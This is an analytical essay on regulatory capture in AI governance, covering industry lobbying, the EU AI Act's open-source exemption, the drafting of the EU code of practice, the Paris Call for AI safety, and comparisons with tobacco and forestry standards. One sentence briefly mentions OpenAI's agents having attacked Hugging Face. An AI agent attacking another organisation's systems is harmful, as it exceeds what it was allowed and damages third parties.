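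Research funding came up in ten interviews. Academics who study large models need computing power that few universities can afford, so they often depend on companies for it. As a former congressional staffer pointed out, a company can support people who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to change their mind. Even if every study it funds is honest, officials may still end up with many papers on a question that interests the company and none on one that doesn't.

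Control of information came up in nine interviews. Companies withhold some facts and publicise others. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies like to share examples of responsible use that make a law look unnecessary. This form of capture is the easiest to prevent, because a legislature can compel disclosure.

Status came up in seven interviews. Some executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that people who really build AI aren't afraid of it. Politicians may also want to be seen with "the cool tech CEO", as one interviewee put it. The problem went deeper in finance, where regulators came to identify with the bankers they supervised. Nobody in the study thought this had happened with AI. It would be hard to prove, since an official who admires an engineer may be right to trust her on engineering.

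Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much it matters that people move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The hire may have helped, but a company as large as Microsoft might have got two seats anyway. The interviewees expected more such moves once there were AI rules to interpret, because companies would value the people who wrote the rules.

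In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) divided the industry's tactics into 27 types and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles.

The count is weaker evidence of how common each tactic is than it seems, because it depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles taken from their own discussion group, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found by a systematic search. Two people read each article separately and at first agreed completely on just 21 of the 100, although they later settled their disagreements by discussion. The list of tactics also includes complaining in public about unfair rules, which is at most influence rather than capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did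 not test whether any tactic changed a rule, so they have shown many attempts at influence but have not measured capture.

### Safety as a reason for rules, and against them

Thomas Metcalf argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture. According to Longterm Wiki, he thinks that powerful incumbents can exploit such rules for economic or political advantage. This is plausible, partly because outsiders have trouble judging the dangers. If Larch says that only a company with a $50 million security system can safely hold a model's weights, a legislator can't easily tell whether that system is needed to stop thieves or Larch wants to keep out competitors. But Larch might be right about the security, and a rule that could be exploited hasn't necessarily been captured.

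A company can also use safety to argue against a law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways a protective technology can help its owner escape regulation. One is to put an activity outside an existing law. In 2018, Google and MasterCard exchanged encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an online ad later bought the product in a shop. Google could say that neither company saw the other's personal data, and so claim to be protecting privacy while it learned more about its users.

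The other way is to change what lawmakers do next. Yew and Judge's example is AI safety tests. Developers describe their tests as rigorous when they present their own safety frameworks, but call the science "nascent" when a government proposes binding rules, as OpenAI did in 2023. In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The industry then pays for research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific and gives lawmakers another reason to wait.

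The two claims are compatible, though. A test can be good enough to warn a company's engineers and still too crude to justify a fine. Independent evaluators, who have no model to sell, also complain about how little the tests reveal. Yew and Judge show that an argument is convenient for the companies, but not that lawmakers would have acted differently without it. They also don't claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone. It is still reasonable to ask any developer that thinks the science is too young for a law what result would change its mind, because a developer that can't name one probably wants more than a delay.

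### One clause in the EU's AI Act

Yew and Judge also describe a case to which Carpenter and Moss's test can be applied. In its 2021 comments on the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, Google asked the EU to "make clear that open-source software is out of scope". It said such software, which anyone may use and alter, was critically important to innovation. The Commission's proposal had no such exemption, but the final Act of 2024 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk systems, fall under the Act's bans, or have to meet its transparency duties.

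The text clearly moved in the direction Google wanted, but it did not go as far as Google's request to exclude open-source software altogether.

It is much less clear that the text moved away from the public interest. Open models let universities and small firms do work they couldn't otherwise afford, and they let outsiders look for faults. But a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, and users can strip out its safeguards. The EU arguably found a sensible compromise by keeping the most dangerous uses inside the law. Someone who puts preventing misuse above everything else will disagree, and nothing in the record proves them wrong.

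Google certainly tried to influence the text, since its request is public, but whether it succeeded is unknown. Other groups wanted similar things. In 2023 Microsoft's GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons, a charity that no AI company owns, were among those that jointly asked the EU to treat open-source developers more gently. The final text would look the same if legislators had listened to them and ignored Google. Settling the matter would take the intermediate drafts, minutes of meetings, or an official willing to say why the wording changed.

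So the case shows only that the result partly matched what was requested, which doesn't prove capture. The argument may yet move to the definition of open source. Meta calls its Llama models open source, although others dispute it, and a company that can stretch the term benefits from the exemption without asking for a new one.

### How governments keep tobacco companies out

If capture is so hard to prove afterwards, it may be better to prevent it by keeping the industry out of rule-making. The best-known attempt is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, a treaty that came into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. (The United States signed it but never ratified it.) The article requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law.

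That sentence leaves a lot open, so in 2008 the parties adopted guidelines. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. Governments should refuse any law the industry drafted or helped draft, and should not accept a voluntary code in place of a binding rule. Nobody who works for the industry should sit on a body that sets tobacco policy, and officials should declare their conflicts of interest.

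Under the guidelines, a cigarette maker can't help draft policy or vote on it, but it can still speak at a public hearing, and governments should require it to hand over accurate information about its products, sales and lobbying.

Countries have applied the rule unevenly. The Philippines went further than most in 2010, when its health department and civil service commission told all public officials to avoid unnecessary contact with the industry. But these instructions could not override an older law that gave the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco regulation. In 2017, Gary Fooks and colleagues compared governments' reports with the guidelines and found that implementation was patchy and often narrow. A health ministry may follow the rule while the companies talk to the finance ministry about tax.

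Civil-society groups also publish a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index. In the 2023 edition, which covered 90 countries, more governments had worsened than improved since the previous edition. Anti-tobacco campaigners score the governments, so their judgement isn't neutral, but their finding agrees with that of Fooks and colleagues. Both measure whether governments keep the industry at a distance. They can't show how much this reduces smoking, because countries that exclude the industry often also raise tobacco taxes and ban advertising.

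### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

The guidelines say outright that the industry's interests and those of public health are in irreconcilable conflict. The case for exclusion also relies on two further premises, which together give this argument:

1. The industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with the purpose of the rule.
2. The industry has a record of deceiving the public and officials.
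3. Rule-makers can get the knowledge they need elsewhere.
4. So the industry should have no part in making the rule.

The first premise fits tobacco well. Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, so a company that sells more of them does more harm. AI has many uses that help people, such as the reading tutor for deaf children, and the tutor's maker does better if the product is safe. But Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that AI governance must confront capitalist interests instead of accommodating them. If the profit motive alone were enough to exclude a company, however, aircraft makers could not help write aviation rules either.

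But beneficial uses don't remove every conflict. A developer's executives have some reason to prevent a catastrophe, since they would die in it along with everyone else. Their company, though, would keep most of the profit from taking a risk, while the rest of the world would bear nearly all of the danger. A frontier developer's interests are close to irreconcilable with those of people who want a moratorium on frontier AI, but both have nearly the same interest in protecting models from thieves. A government could therefore exclude developers from discussions about a moratorium and still invite them to discussions about preventing model theft.

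The second premise is also only partly true of AI. In 2006 an American federal court found that the big tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the effects of smoking. AI companies have broken promises, published selectively and said one thing in public and another in private, but no court has found anything comparable to the tobacco fraud. The heads of several AI companies have signed a statement that their technology might cause human extinction, while tobacco executives spent years denying that cigarettes caused cancer. But much of the proof against the tobacco companies came from internal documents that emerged in lawsuits in the 1990s, some forty years after the deceit began. Frontier AI companies are too young for the absence of such proof to be very reassuring.

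The third premise is the weakest. Doctors could link smoking to lung cancer by studying smokers, without access to cigarette factories. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reconstructed how its agents attacked Hugging Face without records that OpenAI held. But as METR's investigation showed, a company can supply such records without drafting anything. The gap in knowledge is therefore an argument only against banning companies from giving evidence, which even the tobacco guidelines don't do.

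Opponents of exclusion also point out that firms differ. Meta and its rivals have disagreed about open models, and a small company may want the rule that a large one fears. These differences are a good reason to distinguish between companies, but not to trust whichever one sides with the regulator, because the companies may only disagree about which of them should bear the cost of regulation.

Some AI companies also ask for regulation. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 Bletchley summit, observed that challengers as well as market leaders were asking governments to regulate, and argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture. But the former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that only their competitors have to change. Philip Morris, the biggest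 American cigarette maker, likewise supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, while its main rivals opposed it. The company's support did not prove that the law was good for public health, though it may well have been.

A full tobacco-style exclusion therefore goes too far for AI as a whole, but parts of it are easier to defend. Governments could hold meetings with developers in public, refuse industry drafts of clauses where the conflict of interest is sharp, and keep company employees off the committees that make decisions. Wei and colleagues recommend measures that would make exclusion less necessary, including more technical staff in government and research funding from outside the industry. Birhane and colleagues, who call the industry's influence an emergency, still accept that democratic regulators should listen to its concerns.

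Dickinson draws a different conclusion from the same theory. He argues that if organised interests tend to capture new technology laws, legislatures should write fewer of them and let courts apply the general law on fraud, negligence and contracts. Companies would then have less to capture, but courts would usually act after somebody had been harmed, which would be too late if the harm were the kind of catastrophe that the safety rules are meant to prevent.

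### Capture without the companies

Excluding AI companies doesn't guarantee that the remaining drafters will serve the public. *Brainrot* (2026) defines regulatory capture more broadly than this section has, to include rules that favour "other special interest groups" as well as the regulated industry. Rules that favour those groups harm the public in the same way, whether or not one calls it capture.

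Funders are one possible source of influence. A foundation that pays for most of a drafting group's work can steer it by choosing which subjects to support, even if the group takes no money from AI companies. Birhane and colleagues disclose that their laboratory receives money from several foundations, one of them part of the Omidyar Group, whose founder made his fortune in technology. This funding doesn't make their research wrong, but readers should ask the same questions about it that they ask about industry grants to academics.

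A single cause can also dominate. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The theory is named after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists on moral grounds and bootleggers because they could sell more illegal drink. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is a warning about who profits from a sincere campaign, and it doesn't show whether the campaigners are right about the danger. But a group that cares about only one danger may write a rule that ignores every other harm, and if everyone writing it shares that concern, nobody will object.

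*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, healthcare businesses and media companies, and that they could all try to sway a central regulator too. Suppose a bar association helps write a rule that only lawyers may check contracts drafted by chatbots. The rule might protect clients from expensive mistakes or lawyers from cheap competition. To find out which, a critic would have to put the lawyers through the same three-part test as the developers.

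A government can also use safety rules for its own ends. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a powerful regulator could use safety reports to spy on what companies' models can do, demand secret access to their systems, or punish a laboratory that had fallen out of political favour. Developers would know enough to spot a clause allowing this in a draft and would have a strong reason to object, so a government that wanted such a clause would have a motive to exclude them from the drafting.

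## Texts negotiated by companies, governments and civil society together

The main attraction of a multi-stakeholder process is that people with different interests read the same draft, and some catch what others would have missed or quietly accepted. For example, a clause that let a government spy on companies' models would have trouble getting past a committee that included both developers and civil-liberties groups, because each would have its own reason to object.

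They can do this only if they take part, which can mean having a right to attend, the means to attend, or power over the wording. Suppose a ministry invites Larch and a parents' group to four meetings about a rule on outside testing. Both have a right to attend, but the parents' only volunteer can afford to attend only two. At the last meeting, she proposes that every update should count as a new model. The chair thanks her and moves on. If the rule could not pass without her group's vote, he would have to bargain with her.

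Numbers in the room are a poor measure of that power. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a meeting of 180 people in Geneva in July 2026, of whom 70 came from civil society and only 17 from industry. Participants still complained of a distance between "participation and agency", and said that international AI processes rarely reveal how anyone's contribution affects the outcome. (The meeting wasn't drafting a binding text, which may be why so few companies bothered to come.)

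### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's code of practice accompanies duties that the AI Act has imposed on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act gives companies and civil society different roles in writing the code. The European Commission's AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing it up, while civil-society groups, academics and others "may support the process".

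In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen outside experts to do the drafting, and about 1,000 participants could send them comments, according to Euronews (2025). The experts included Yoshua Bengio and Anka Reuel, the Stanford evaluation researcher. They ran four working groups on transparency and copyright, assessing the gravest risks, technical protections, and how companies should govern themselves. The participants, who ranged from frontier developers to authors' societies and campaign groups, had no vote.

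The first draft came out in mid-November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The second appeared just before Christmas, with comments due in mid-January, and the third followed in March 2025. Between drafts, the working groups met online and the experts held separate workshops for developers. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* notes that the final text was due in May. The experts delivered it on 10 July, in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

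Independent experts wrote the code, though companies could comment on it and could later refuse to sign. The Commission and the member states then judged the code adequate and approved it in August.

### Three clauses from draft to draft

The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer of an advanced model would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become voluntary. The final code partly reversed the change by requiring developers to consider whether their model poses a systemic risk to fundamental rights, but only four risks automatically count as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

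The list got shorter while developers were lobbying for a shorter one, but the Act's definition of systemic risk is another plausible reason for the change. That definition covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and a weak model can also discriminate against job applicants. An expert could have moved discrimination off the list for that reason, without any lobbying.

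The third draft of the copyright chapter would have made developers take reasonable steps to check how other people had collected the data they supplied. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five measures in the final chapter, and that check isn't one of them. Dropping it suited developers, who buy or download a lot of data, and hurt authors and publishers. The drafters could again point to the Act, which requires a developer to have a policy for obeying copyright law but not to investigate its suppliers.

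Google and other developers lost the argument over outside testing. They said that making it compulsory went further than the Act, but the third draft and the final code both require it, with exceptions. A developer must have qualified independent evaluators test an advanced model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked for evaluators early and couldn't find any. The second exception could become a loophole if developers make the work unattractive to evaluators.

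The first two clauses moved towards what the industry wanted, but nobody has shown that its lobbying caused this or that the public was worse off as a result, both of which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires.

### Separate workshops and emojis

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, think the process was unfair from the start. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on insider interviews and lobbying papers, concludes that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and obtained a much weaker code than was possible. The main advantage was separate workshops where developers could talk to the people drafting the code, with whom others had far less contact. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, which summarises the investigation, says civil-society groups could often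 do little more than react with emojis on an online platform.

Money widened the difference. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that five American technology companies together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That sum covers all such rules, not just the code, but a company with that kind of budget has staff who can read a long draft over Christmas.

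In June 2025 the two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, Euronews reported. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups accused the Commission of failing to respond to their concerns.

The Commission had announced the separate workshops when it invited people to take part in 2024, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. It reasoned that developers would have to carry out the code, and the wording of the Act also supports giving them a larger role. These are fair reasons to ask developers more questions, but they don't explain why a children's charity or a university laboratory couldn't listen. Reading the minutes afterwards is a poor substitute for contradicting a claim on the spot.

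Many in the industry thought the experts leaned the other way. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and the second draft's rules as "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". The Disruptive Competition Project, part of a technology trade association, criticised "regulatory overreach" in the third draft in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*. Küsters's *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* instead warned that American companies' influence could leave a meaningless document that merely legitimised what they already did.

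Each side has a reason to complain about any draft that is still open to change, because a satisfied participant gets no further concessions. Complaints from both sides therefore don't show that a draft is balanced.

The critics have a stronger case on access than on results. The experts gave developers better access than anyone else, yet the finished code still includes outside testing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the code requires extensive measures against malicious misuse, which the Act covers relatively little. It also argues that the Act leaves developers a lot of discretion, and that industry involvement in standards and codes could weaken the limits on AI agents.

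### Who signed, and why they bothered

Before the code was finished, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on signing. The American government wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the Commission's industry critics of trying to put the interests of a few companies before those of 1,000 stakeholders. A day after the code was published, Meta and Google were still undecided and OpenAI was studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*.

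By early August more than two dozen companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules.

The refusals did less damage than they would have done to a purely voluntary text, because the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. Suppose following the code would cost a company called Larch $8 million a year, and proving compliance another way would cost it $12 million. The drafters could add clauses costing Larch up to $4 million a year before it would prefer not to sign. Now suppose the code has no law behind it, and refusing to sign would cost Larch only $1 million in bad publicity. Larch wouldn't sign even the original draft unless the drafters cut the cost of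 following it to about $1 million.

The Act also strengthened the drafters' position because the Commission could have written common rules itself if they had failed to produce an adequate code in time. A company that blocked agreement would have risked ending up with a text it had less influence over. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the EU's approach would offer lessons even while many governments were moving away from hard regulation. The pressure on companies to agree is the hardest part of that approach to copy without a statute.

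### The Paris Call

No statute backs the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. French President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting on 9 November 2026, partly by video, with about fifty participants. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists heads of government, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, Bengio and other researchers, UN officials, and civil-society representatives. The EU had the most experience of writing such a text with companies, but it sent no official representative, according to the attendance list in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

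Six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed, as did ten companies, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to smaller developers such as Cohere and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, also names four organisations from outside government and industry: LawZero, Bengio's research group; SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' safety frameworks; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French institute for international relations.

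The Dutch government instead lists nine states and nine companies. Its three extra states are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, whose leaders attended. The nine states are exactly France and the eight other countries at the meeting, so the Dutch ministry may have copied the attendance list. However, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an endorser.

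Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary took part in the talks. Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier, so they don't object to every joint text.

The full text, in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three main commitments:

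1. To establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". The signatories would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository.
2. To uphold "responsibility and accountability for all actors in the AI ecosystem". Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and to build ways of shutting them down, including during training.
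3. To set up "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", covering serious cyber incidents and cases where a developer loses control of a model. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

The shared repository could be useful because developers now report their tests in ways that are hard to compare. A government-run whistleblower channel would also let OpenAI's staff report concerns to someone other than their employer, a month after the dismissals that frightened some of them.

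Other passages give developers more discretion. Under the second commitment, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, along with independent evaluation. A few lines later, developers promise only to support such evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already limits what its evaluators may see can continue to do so without breaking this promise. SaferAI signed even though it had scored the companies' existing frameworks poorly.

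Stanciuc reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) thinks the call lacks enforcement power, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The year before, CeSIA had helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked for such limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the statement's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

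Past conduct gives these critics some support. The call cites commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, although the French presidency presented it as the first text to bring together companies' commitments to an internationally coordinated response. Mistral AI, which signed the call, broke the promise it made in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

### Who held the pen in Paris

France hosted the meeting and published the text that evening, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), so French officials probably prepared most of it in advance and circulated it. Neither the French nor the Dutch publication names a drafter, and the organisers did not publish earlier versions, so outsiders can't tell whether LawZero and SaferAI shaped the wording or were only asked to sign it.

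The text assigns tasks to policymakers, researchers and developers but never mentions civil society. Groups that signed as researchers have a role in the evaluation framework, but a union or a parents' group would have no task.

The governments weren't neutral between the companies and the public, either. Shortly before the meeting, Canada had announced that it would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, which also signed. A mixed process is supposed to set independent interests against one another, but a government with a stake in a developer shares some of that developer's interests.

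The Paris Call cites a short statement of 21 September 2026 by 22 political leaders and no companies, which appears in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) credits Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, with launching it. Like the Paris Call, the statement isn't binding. Of the six states that signed in Paris, all but France had a leader or minister on the earlier list.

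| | Call for Control (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Political leaders only | States, companies and four other organisations |
| Testing before release | "Mandatory", under the companies' own safety protocols | Evaluation framework, with no duty to test before release |
| Outside evaluators | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support them "as appropriate" |
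| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers promise mechanisms to do so |
| International body | Governments should explore a new institution | Signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

Within seven weeks, the same five governments signed firmer language on testing when companies were absent and softer language when they were present. That is what one would expect if governments had to soften the language to get companies to sign. But the presence of companies wasn't the only difference. French officials, whose government had not signed the September text, may have preferred softer wording for their own reasons. Also, the leaders in September were telling others what to do, which required nothing of the leaders themselves, whereas the developers in Paris were making promises about their own conduct. The developers' promise to build shutdown mechanisms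 is worth more than a demand that they do so, but only slightly more if nobody checks whether they keep it.

Open models raise the same difficulty. The Paris Call weighs the danger of users removing safeguards against the benefits of open development. Mistral AI and Hugging Face depend on open models, so they had a motive to ask for that balance, but so did others, as was also true of the AI Act's open-source exemption.

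### Rival standards for the same forest

There are only a few mixed texts on AI, all of them recent. Forestry has about thirty years of experience with mixed standards, and it offers an unusually good comparison because a mixed body and an industry body wrote rival standards for the same product.

Environmental groups, timber traders and organisations of forest peoples founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. Each member belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between richer and poorer countries, and a motion needs a majority in every chamber. Timber companies therefore cannot outvote the environmentalists by bringing in more allies.

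The American forest and paper industry's trade association responded in the mid-1990s with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). As with Responsible Care, the association's members had to join the initiative, and at first they reported on their own compliance.

The two standards reflected who had written them. The FSC required outside audits from the beginning, restricted the conversion of natural forests into plantations and protected the rights of indigenous peoples. The early SFI standard mostly required companies to have policies and programmes, and let them choose the details. It allowed clear-cuts averaging up to 120 acres, while the FSC set much lower limits in some American regions.

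The gap later narrowed as the SFI introduced outside audits, separated from the trade association and gave environmental and social members seats on its board. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that campaigners' public comparisons of the two schemes had pushed the weaker one to improve. If she is right, the mixed body raised standards even among companies that never joined it. But a stricter standard can lose members to a looser one when companies are free to choose. The industry's scheme went on to cover more North American forest than its rival, at least partly because landowners found it easier to meet.

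It is harder to show that either standard protects forests. Allen Blackman and colleagues studied FSC certification in Mexico in 2018 and could not detect any reduction in deforestation. Greenpeace International, which had helped found the FSC, left the same year because it thought the council applied its rules too unevenly. Equal votes gave environmentalists influence over the text, but they had less control over the auditors in each country.

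### When civil society has a seat and leaves

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied multi-stakeholder initiatives for about a decade, concluded in 2020 that they had not proved effective at holding companies to account, protecting people's rights or compensating victims, though they could be good places for companies and campaigners to talk and learn from one another. It reviewed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies in industries such as mining, farming and clothing. Very few gave the people affected, such as farm workers, a place on the governing body.

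Much of MSI Integrity's evidence concerned the initiatives' rules and procedures, and it could not show how the same workers would have fared without the initiatives. Its more troubling argument, which doesn't depend on that comparison, is that seeing campaigners and companies cooperate can persuade a government that it needn't legislate, just as a company's voluntary promise can.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work with outsiders on AI's effects. Its formal structure was better than most because corporate and non-corporate members had equal numbers of board seats. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, joined about two years later and resigned in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that membership had not led the companies to consult such groups more systematically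 or change their attitudes. Access Now also wanted a ban on some uses of facial recognition, which the partnership did not support.

Equal seats on a board don't give civil society groups the power to change what companies do. The Partnership on AI mostly produced research and recommendations, so members who lost an argument there could carry on as before. Access Now drew some attention by resigning, but a group can resign only once and stops seeing drafts when it does.

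### Giving a seat some weight

The FSC's voting chambers solve one part of this problem. Suppose a committee has twelve developers, six civil-society members and six officials. If a clause needs a simple majority of thirteen, the developers can pass it with one outside vote. If it needs a majority in each group, they need the votes of four civil-society members and four officials.

However, chambers are better at protecting an existing rule than at creating a new one. Six of the twelve developers could block any clause they disliked, and if deadlock means no rule, they benefit from delay. Chambers work best when there is a deadline and a default that applies if members can't agree, as in the EU, where the Commission could have written the rules itself. Developers then have to compare the compromise with what officials would impose, and so do campaign groups tempted to hold out for everything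 they want.

Votes are also of little use to people who can't afford to prepare for them. Participants in Geneva called money the largest and least discussed part of the divide in AI, and those who worked on plans for citizens' assemblies wanted funds from several sources, so that nobody depended on one donor. One per cent of what the five companies spent on EU lobbying in 2025 would pay for 25 experts to follow a code through four drafts, if each needed forty working days at €350 a day. The money could come from a levy on developers, but a public body should choose who receives it, because a group that Larch pays directly may hesitate to oppose Larch's definition of a new model.

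Drafters should also publish every version, say who made each of the main proposals, and explain why they accepted or rejected it. American agencies already have to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule. If the EU's experts had done the same for each clause, it would be much easier to tell whether discrimination moved to the optional list because of the Act's definition or because of a meeting with developers. Companies would have to give up some privacy in negotiation, but they could still submit trade secrets in a confidential annex, with a public summary of what the annex was meant to prove.

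Finally, a member who loses should be able to publish a dissent in the text itself. Access Now had to choose between lending its name to the partnership and leaving. A right to dissent would let a group sign the clauses it supports and explain what is wrong with the others. Companies would use this right too, and a text with ten dissents would look less impressive than one with none. But readers would know what the signatories had agreed to. In Paris, SaferAI could have endorsed the shared repository while noting that it had found most "existing practices" inadequate.

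## Technical standards committees

Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so following the EU's code of practice doesn't bring one. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested, reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Committees of experts write these standards, often on time their employers pay for.

### From proposal to publication

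Two committees matter most for AI. The main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, share a subcommittee called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. The members of all four bodies are countries, each represented by a national standards organisation such as Germany's DIN.

| Stage | ISO/IEC | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the countries voting must agree, and at least five must offer an expert | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
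| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | The same, with Commission officials observing |
| Comments | Countries comment on a committee draft | Comments come mainly during the enquiry |
| Enquiry | Countries vote: two-thirds must be in favour and no more than a quarter against | Countries vote, and the public may comment |
| Final vote | Countries vote again, unless the draft passed without technical changes | Countries vote again, with larger ones counting for more |
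| Publication | ISO and IEC publish | CEN and CENELEC publish, then the Commission decides whether to list the standard |

A company never votes in its own name, but its employees can join the working group that writes the text, where they speak as individuals, and the national "mirror committee" that decides how their country will vote. The working group's editor maintains the draft, and its convenor judges when there is consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, so a convenor can move on despite one stubborn expert but shouldn't do so if all the consumer groups object. If 30 countries then vote on an ISO/IEC draft, eight votes against will stop it.

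JTC 21 has since dropped one of these checks to save time. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes exceptional measures that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. If a draft passes its enquiry, they may now publish it without a final vote. They also asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active. Anyone in a member country can still comment during the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). But if the working group rewrites a clause after reading the comments, the countries may never vote on the new wording.

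### Private authors of a public law

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system. It leaves most of the detail to standards, and most makers may assess their own systems. A maker that follows a listed harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but only for the duties the standard covers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

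In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the Act to the private experts who write the standards, but neither draft nor vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission can refuse to list a finished standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one that it has listed. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law.

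### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct requires participants to get permission before revealing who said what in a meeting. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and adding others whom colleagues had described as members.

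| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company employees worked for European firms, most of which had just one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

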